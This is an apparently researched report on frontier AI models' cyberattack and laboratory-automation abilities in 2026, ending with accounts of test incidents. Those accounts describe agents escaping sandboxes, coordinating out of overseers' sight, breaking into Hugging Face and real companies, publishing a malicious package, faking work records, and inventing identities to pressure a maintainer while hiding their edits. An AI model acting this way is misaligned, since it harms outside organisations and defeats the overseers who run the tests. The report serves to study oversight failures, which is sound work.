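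Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of completing all of them, so GPT-6.2 Astra's real rate on this network is probably higher than that. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy even though it could complete nearly all of The Last Ones, so Zero Energy must require something more. AISI does not rule out that Sol would have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

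According to Thesis9, AISI described the two Astra models' work as "original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, none of which AISI had seen models do in its ranges before. Testing a hypothesis is a more demanding use of feedback than retrying a failed command, because the model has to design an experiment whose result will be useful whether the hypothesis is right or wrong.

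According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the success rates do not apply to the public versions of the models because the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

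Because of the mistake, the models did not have to break in from outside, which AISI plans to test separately in the next version. The comparison with The Last Ones is still valid, because that range began from initial access by design. But the mistake makes the result weaker evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which AISI considers the test to support for both models. A model can earn that rating by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, and an attack that begins inside the network leaves out the initial break-in.

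The range was also smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users. The models had less to search through but fewer human mistakes to exploit, and they had no internet access. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. That seems right for their technical skill, but the result doesn't show whether they could avoid detection, because no security team was watching.

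### Real software

A model that can take over a simulated network might still depend on flaws that are rare outside the simulation. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests therefore use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Some challenges require a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, while others involve a known flaw in a realistic setup. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

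| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to how often a model will fail. Astra still failed most challenges in both groups. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

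During these tests, Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in the engine of a common browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for the test, so this flaw alone would not compromise an ordinary user's browser. A third let a phone app change or delete text messages that it only had permission to read. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the people who can fix them.

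In OpenAI's own assessments, Astra worked with experts to find previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. These results seem to conflict with Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently, or the experts' help may explain the difference. OpenAI does not say in its announcement how much the experts guided Astra, so these cases are better evidence that Astra can find serious flaws than that it can do so alone.

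Automated benchmarks remove the experts, but their scores can be inflated by contamination, where a model has met the answers in its training data. OpenAI suspected this when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so it built a new version from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model by the consultancy noze. Some of the drop may be because the new flaws were harder, but the perfect score was still a poor guide to how Astra would handle flaws it had never seen. While working on the new version, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

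The public evidence on Mythos Preview is less specific. AISI observed it finding and exploiting vulnerabilities autonomously, but in challenges and ranges where testers had planted weaknesses, which differs from finding a flaw in software that its developers believe is sound. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to the model through Project Glasswing, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models.

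Over two weeks, AISI staff also had several models search a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, a version used to test changes. The models found a configuration mistake, previously unknown to AISI, that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This search shows less autonomy than Zero Energy does because staff directed it, but the mistake was real and was in a cloud system, which Zero Energy lacks.

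### What follows for defended networks

Defenders who watch a network can shut out an attacker when a failed step raises an alarm. In the earlier 32-step example, this cut the attacker's chance of success from 97% to 18%, even though only half of the failures raised an alarm. How much a security team hinders a model like Astra therefore depends largely on how often the model triggers an alarm.

*Sovereign by necessity?* cites an NCSC assessment from March 2026 that AI models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from a group including the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested leading systems in June on ranges with some defences. The systems completed a fair share of the tasks and got past some protections on individual machines, but they left warning signs, varied widely from run to run and struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in. Zero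 Energy suggests that models have largely overcome their difficulty with long chains of steps, but they may still leave warning signs. On Irregular's short tests of evasion, Astra scored 52%, about the same as Sol's 51%, although Astra improved on every other type of test.

Relying on this would be risky. Irregular's evasion score comes from part of a set of only 22 challenges. In AISI's early ranges, setting off alarms had no consequences, so models gained nothing by avoiding detection. Nobody knows how well Astra could evade detection if its success depended on it.

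Detection also helps only if someone responds in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours could start on Friday evening and finish on Saturday morning, when many organisations have no security staff at work. Software could respond faster, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Attackers can tolerate many mistakes, but an automated defence can do harm if it wrongly shuts down a system such as a hospital's records.

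Even a low success rate is useful to criminals when each attempt is cheap. Suppose the model failed against monitored networks 95% of the time. At $168 per attempt, an attacker who tried many such networks would spend about $3,400 per successful break-in, assuming that attempts were independent and failures cost as much as successes. A good security team would stop most attacks on its organisation, but an attacker willing to target any organisation would still find victims.

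Actual attacks have been less sophisticated than the tests. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. None of the weaknesses were new, and the attackers mostly combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones. When models from four large developers reached real systems during security tests that summer, most also got in by basic means. For now, the greatest danger is probably to organisations with old, unfixed weaknesses, because an agent can find these quickly and cheaply.

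KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Reducing exposure makes it harder for an attacker to get in, but does much less against a model that starts inside, as the Astra models did.

A model in training or internal use already runs on its developer's computers, and the developer may not yet know how capable it is. The unintended foothold makes Zero Energy less informative about attacks from outside, but it makes the test more like a case where a developer's own model tries to get past its limits. Careful configuration did not stop either Astra model, so a developer would also need to notice such an attempt and interrupt it within hours.

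## Can AI close the loop in biology and chemistry?

In the leading demonstrations up to late 2026, AI models designed experiments, read the results and chose what to test next, while robots did much of the laboratory work. People still prepared the materials, set up the equipment and fixed what went wrong. The loop works, but it is slower and noisier than in software, and it often depends on suppliers and laboratory staff who can refuse to take part.

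### The four stages

Chemists often describe their work as a cycle in which they design an experiment, make the samples, test them with instruments and analyse the measurements to help design the next experiment. A self-driving laboratory automates as much of this cycle as possible. Robots dispense liquids and carry samples between machines, instruments take the measurements, and ordinary software schedules the work and stores the data. People stock the chemicals, load the machines and clear faults.

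Robots alone do not close the loop, because a machine that tests mixtures from a fixed list does not use its results to choose the next one, however fast it works. According to *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), engineers have made more progress in automating the making and testing than in automating the step from analysis back to design. Programs with fixed rules handle that step badly when a result is unexpected. A language model can make some of the judgments involved, such as whether an odd reading is a discovery or a failed sample.

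In an early example from 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to web search, technical documentation and laboratory robots. The resulting system, Coscientist, planned and ran chemical reactions. Zhu and Cai class it with controlled experiments that can show something is feasible. Such experiments don't show whether a system could run unattended repeatedly or work with other instruments.

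### Six rounds of protein synthesis

OpenAI ran a much larger test with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory that can be run remotely. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions, with 78 mixtures per plate and four copies of each. A program rejected designs the equipment could not run. Robots carried out the rest, and GPT-5 received the protein yields before designing the next round.

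| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no experimental data |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract; a computer, internet access, fuller data and the paper holding the cost record |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
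| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of scoring designs before testing |

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and its yield was 27% higher. The project's totals are inconsistent, but the cost result does not depend on which total is right. Smith and colleagues give 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in one place, and over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in another, while the rounds in the table add up to 28,008 mixtures.

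GPT-5's contribution is harder to determine. The big jump in performance came in round 4, just after staff changed the DNA, the cell extract, the model's tools and the information it received. Because these changes coincided, nobody can say how much each contributed.

The cost figures also suggest that the staff deserve a good part of the credit. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier record mixture. Ginkgo's robots added a standard amount of each to every reaction, in both cases less than the record mixture used. On the published figures, using less extract and DNA accounts for about half of the saving, and the higher yield for most of the rest. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that worked well with less extract.

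Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that ran the robots. After GPT-5 noted inconsistent measurements in the first round, staff reformulated several of the solutions. They also ran the follow-up tests by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from tests of this kind. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the work needed human oversight and that the saving was demonstrated for only one protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared in easily visible amounts.

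Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors that the checking program missed. One was a mistake in converting units, and that plate produced no protein. To allow for rejections, the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as they needed, so its own error rate was higher than two in 480.

### One pass at protein design

OpenAI's protein work of November 2026 focused on the design stage. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target.

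The same report notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a 19% success rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets and 22% to 35% of its designs bound. These rates come from separate experiments, and success depends heavily on the choice of target, so they do not show which model is best.

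GPT-6.2 did much better at altering proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. It also redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies, and 179 of the 272 new versions bound.

An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If every design had that chance of binding, testing 26 would give a 95% chance of at least one success without a second round. But this also means the results provide little evidence about whether AI can close the loop. The second experiment was a different task, so it did not test whether GPT-6.2 could learn from the 287 designs that failed.

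### Slow and noisy results

An agent attacking a computer network can try something, fail and try again within seconds. Ginkgo's reactions usually ran for 20 hours before the robots measured them, which is longer than GPT-6.2 Astra typically took to take over AISI's hardest simulated network. The six rounds of reactions took six months. GPT-5 had almost 150,000 measurements to learn from by the end, but only five chances to revise its designs between rounds.

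A faster model would not speed up the loop much. Liu and colleagues replayed a chemistry experiment with an agent in charge. In most runs, the agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning, but each measurement would have taken 15 minutes, so most of the time would have gone to waiting for the instrument.

Laboratory results are also noisy. A program usually gives the same output when someone runs it twice, but copies of the same mixture on one of Ginkgo's plates typically varied by 17%, even after the staff's improvements. With four copies of each mixture, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

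17% × √(2/4) ≈ 12%

so one mixture has to beat another by about 24%, or two standard errors, before the difference clearly stands out from chance. To detect a 10% improvement as reliably, the laboratory would need about 23 copies of each. Picking the best of thousands of noisy results also favours lucky ones, which is a good reason to retest the winners.

Testing many mixtures in parallel makes up for some of this. Patterns can emerge from thousands of reactions even when no single comparison is reliable, which OpenAI gives as the reason scale mattered. But parallel testing uses up materials, and Smith and colleagues report that these dominate the cost of automated experiments. Physical equipment also wears out. A software agent can often restore a backup, but Zhu and Cai point out that a laboratory cannot always undo what an experiment has done.

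### Does hands-on skill still hold novices back?

People who doubt that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon often argue that laboratory work takes practical skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet plus leading models of the time with safety classifiers switched off.

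Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, though the data were also compatible with no benefit.

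AI helped novices far more with biology tasks done at a computer than with physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The difference suggests that something about physical work limits what a novice can do with good advice.

Lack of manual skill explains only part of the trial's result. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes careful handling. It helped less with a task where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Better models could correct these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to handle equipment, and newer models may become better at teaching that too. So although the trial is good evidence about the chatbots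 of mid-2025, it is weak evidence that the barrier will last.

### Would a robotic laboratory remove the barrier?

A robot can replace manual skill in the laboratory, but someone has to make the robot work. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 only filled in a digital form listing the ingredients and amounts for each reaction, within limits that staff had set. A customer with no practical skill could in principle do the same, but only for a procedure that the laboratory's staff had already built and tested. The company would supply the skill that the customer lacked, and it could refuse the job.

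Someone with a private robotic laboratory would not need the company's consent, but they would have to buy, program and maintain the machines, which few novices could do. Programming may become easier. Zhu and Cai describe the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic previewed in August 2026, as a common software layer through which agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable device.

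None of these demonstrations comes close to the fully automated engineering cycle in OpenAI's top risk tier for biology. Progress toward that cycle could come from robotics and laboratory software as well as better models, so a developer that tests only its models could miss some of it.

### Suppliers and remote laboratories as checkpoints

Physical experiments need materials, which gives suppliers a chance to intervene. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If a sequence matches, a specialist can review the order and ask the customer who they are and what the DNA is for. This check works the same way whether a person or an AI agent designed the sequence.

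Screening's two main weaknesses are that it protects only where suppliers carry it out, and that it detects similarity to known sequences more easily than it detects what an unfamiliar sequence would do. As models become better at designing new proteins, suppliers will increasingly need tools that predict function.

A remote laboratory can check a customer's identity, institution and purpose before opening an account. It can also learn more about an experiment than a DNA supplier can, because it handles the materials, the procedure and the results. Its staff can review the whole plan in advance and stop the work partway through. If an AI agent submits the experiments, the laboratory needs to know which person or organisation is responsible for it. Developers can restrict access too. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for the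 company's life-science model.

These checks protect much less against misuse or accidents in a laboratory that already has the materials and equipment. The main safeguard there is to control which operations an agent may start. An agent can freely read files or analyse measurements, since this changes nothing physical, but a person should authorize it to start an instrument or use up a sample.

### A laboratory agent with limited authority

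Liu and colleagues built an agent that follows this principle and tested it on finding the best way to make an organic dye. The agent proposed 24 reactions and four controls. Chemists reviewed the plan and prepared the samples by hand. The agent then chose the order in which an instrument measured them, interpreted the results and decided which measurements to repeat.

Before it could start, a researcher had to approve a set of limits covering the goal, the measuring method, the permitted samples, the amount drawn from each and the total number of measurements. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's ability to act. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual measurements. Software put each request through four checks:

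1. The agent's own software, which runs on the laboratory's server, confirmed that the emergency stop was off, that the researcher had enabled the agent and that the request fitted the approved limits.
2. The records system confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to a project the researcher was allowed to use. It then logged the request before passing it on.
3. A program on the instrument's computer tried to reserve the instrument. It refused if another session was using the instrument, if the queue was full or if the method was not on the approved list.
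4. Straight after submission, the software checked the instrument's status to catch any run that had failed to start. The instrument's own safety interlocks remained outside the agent's control.

Each refusal came with an error message explaining the reason, so the agent could correct the request or wait. In 465 uses of its tools, the agent received 12 refusals or deferrals. Most prevented problems such as measuring a sample twice or competing with another user for the instrument. Only one directly tested the agent's authority, when the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled it to act. After the refusal, the agent posted the request for the researcher to review, whereas the OpenAI model behind the GitHub posting had looked for a way around its limit. A single case cannot show how reliably the agent would behave this way.

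The agent worked for as long as 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results in that time. It flagged two probable failed sample transfers, and independent analysis confirmed its choice of the best reaction. In the replays of stored measurements, it typically reached the best sample at about the seventh measurement, while a random order took 14.5 on average. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with standard optimisation programs, which might have done as well.

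A person, not the agent, bypassed the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. Because the interface had no way to amend an approved plan, the change went straight into the database without the usual approval. It did no harm, but it showed that someone with database access could alter limits that the agent could not.

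The experiment also did not test the emergency stop, which is designed to block new requests but let a measurement already under way finish. That is reasonable for an instrument analysing a tiny sample, but it could be dangerous with a robot mixing reactive chemicals. None of the four checks assesses whether an experiment is hazardous, so a dangerous reaction could pass all of them if the researcher had approved it.

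### Recognising hazards

Models could help people spot such hazards, but the evidence so far suggests that they miss too many to do it alone. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 164 laboratory tasks, from harmless ones to some that a model should refuse outright. The models saw pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. They answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, then had to identify the hazards and plan a safe course of action in their own words.

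| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Serious risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5% |

On average, the models scored 32 points lower on the open-ended test than on multiple choice, while people scored less than 5 points lower. The models often overlooked transparent glassware, a serious weakness in a laboratory. Their plans were also worse than their scores suggested. GPT-4o, as the judge, gave its own plans an average of 78 out of 100, but only 33% of them agreed with the experts' plans.

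These results predate GPT-6, and the newest models may do considerably better. GPT-5.2, which had the highest safety score in the table, helped write the tasks, so its score may be inflated. The test also involved no physical work. A model that overlooks a flask in a picture might knock it over when controlling a robot arm, or might notice it as the arm moves closer.

When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from two models' instructions, both models' safety scores dropped substantially. A laboratory that uses an agent should therefore write its safety rules into the harness and have a person assess the hazards before approving the agent's limits.

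## What went wrong when such models were tested?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests designed for simulated targets. In most cases, a testing company had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. In OpenAI's own tests, the agents broke out of the test environment. The known damage was limited, but the developers often took weeks or months to notice the break-ins.

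### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could attack software. OpenAI had trained the research model to work persistently and in groups, and never intended to release it. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a hidden flag as proof. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work and ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access.

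The first warning signs came two months earlier, during training. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent's spreadsheet task depended on online files it could not open. It tried to break through to the internet and failed. |
| May 12–13 | Agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. |
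| May 26 | Agents reached the internet. Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and some of the forbidden access. |
| June 26–27 | Agents took control of the shared service. An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they let it continue. |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed the service. Staff found the break-in and took the service offline. |
| July 7–9 | OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. |
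| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part. |

The agents escaped their sandboxes by exploiting flaws in internal software that the sandboxes shared. They then used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers, download four private code repositories and copy some private data. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

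According to Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face noticed the attack first, cut off the agents' access on July 13, and later recovered about 17,600 of their actions. OpenAI made the connection a week later, and only because agents had also attacked its own research systems and set off an alarm there. By then, 55 days had passed since an OpenAI team first saw agents using the internet without permission. Staff had dealt with the earlier alerts one at a time. When the tests resumed on July 7, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

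Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents gave up their chance of completing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help other agents.

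The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for the answers online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any improperly obtained flag, and they attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some also developed ways to falsify the record, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contain faked entries, all small and obvious tests.

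Wijk and colleagues read the agents' raw reasoning, so their account of the motive is probably the better one. But they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to go through most of the material. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. All three occurred in capture-the-flag challenges that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions put no limits on where the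 models could look for the flag. The models got into real systems by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real, but it continued, in some runs assuming that the company must be part of the exercise.

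Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It worked hard to open an account there, at one point trying to get money for a phone number. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages. The scanner leaked its login details, and Claude used them to enter the company's database. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

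In the third case, an internal research model's target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real and unrelated to the challenge.

Anthropic halted its security tests on July 23, the day it began the review, and found all three incidents the next day. The oldest dated from April. By July 30 it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

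The search had also missed some runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and research. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to stop them.

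### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in the tests described in its *Incident Report*. It wanted to see what models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, so it let agents download tools and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people, organisations or services.

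In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

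Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions appear to have occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of Sol's 35. But the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found them. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol used an access key that another developer's agent had left in public, so Sol might not have overstepped without that earlier run.

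AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing data on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour. This was the fastest response of all the cases, although the alert came from general network monitoring and nobody was watching the test itself.

### Other tests by Irregular

Irregular's configuration mistake affected other developers too. On July 29, the company told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. The model had also found and used login details for the site. Irregular has found no impact beyond the site's own data.

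A week later, Meta confirmed a similar case. According to CTV News, Meta said that its model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service after Irregular inadvertently gave the model internet access. The News carried a report from unnamed sources that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered an unnamed company's internal systems. Irregular attributed the case to the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed.

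In May, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three organisations during a cybersecurity test, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public code. The case became public only in September, through *The Wall Street Journal*. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases, and that the company had not disclosed them because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, an academic comparison of the incidents, relies on statements that Google and Irregular made to reporters, and treats the details as provisional because he found no public technical report from Google. The claim that Gemini stopped therefore rests on Google's word, and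 even by that account the model had already broken in.

In an initial scan, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had attacked outsiders during its tests, though other evaluators have found such incidents.

| Case | How agents reached the internet | Known effect on outsiders | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | Broke out of the sandbox | Break-in at Hugging Face; private code and data taken | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days from break-in until OpenAI made the connection |
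| Anthropic at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Four incidents; data and login details taken | Anthropic, searching old records | Up to 3 months for the first three incidents, about 7 for the fourth |
| AISI | Intended access | Attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code; no resulting harm found | AISI's security staff | Up to 3 days |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Break-in at one website | Irregular | Not published |
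| Google at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Break-ins at three organisations; reportedly no data taken | Irregular | About 2 months |
| Meta at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Break-in at one company; systems reportedly altered | Not published | Not published |

### How much did the set-up cause?

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the Claude incidents a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. There is a good case for this, since Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The cases at Irregular also shouldn't count as four independent discoveries about four developers' models, because one mistake by that testing company exposed them all.

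But this explanation does not cover OpenAI's own tests, where agents defeated the isolation, or AISI's, where the connection was intentional. An open connection also only makes misbehavior possible. All 122 of AISI's runs had one, and AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of them.

The rate of misbehavior varied greatly between tests. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one in 23,500 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one in 12. Some of the difference is because AISI counted less serious actions. Its task was also hard, and one model was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often agents would misbehave elsewhere.

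### Did the models think the targets were simulated?

A capture-the-flag challenge instructs a model to attack something. If the model sincerely believes that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, attacking a real company is a factual mistake. Anthropic gave roughly this explanation in July, citing the models' written reasoning, but withdrew it in September, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

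Anthropic had meanwhile tested the explanation on Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, without the surrounding history. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. The model could recognise real systems, so something about the long run was distorting its interpretation of the evidence.

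The researchers then replayed the run from the point where Claude was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Claude wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If Claude had taken those actions because it falsely believed the internet was not real, weakening that belief should have made them less common.

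When the results included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, Claude never went ahead with the original plan, although in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated way to publish the package. Reminders about scope also worked, but only briefly. Claude stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three steps since. Anthropic suspects that momentum affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

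Replays are imperfect because another copy of Claude had to generate what would have happened next, and language models graded most of the results. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages, and more important here.

The other Claude models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often in replays that included clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, then wrongly concluded that it was a replica.

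In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this newest model had stopped by itself, but that now looks partly like luck. When researchers replayed the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would need about 130 actions to be more likely than not to stop. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

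False belief explains even less of the OpenAI incident, because those agents knew they were attacking real systems and were mainly mistaken about how the scorer worked. AISI has also analyzed what its agents understood, and the results so far are mixed.

### Cheating and impossible tasks

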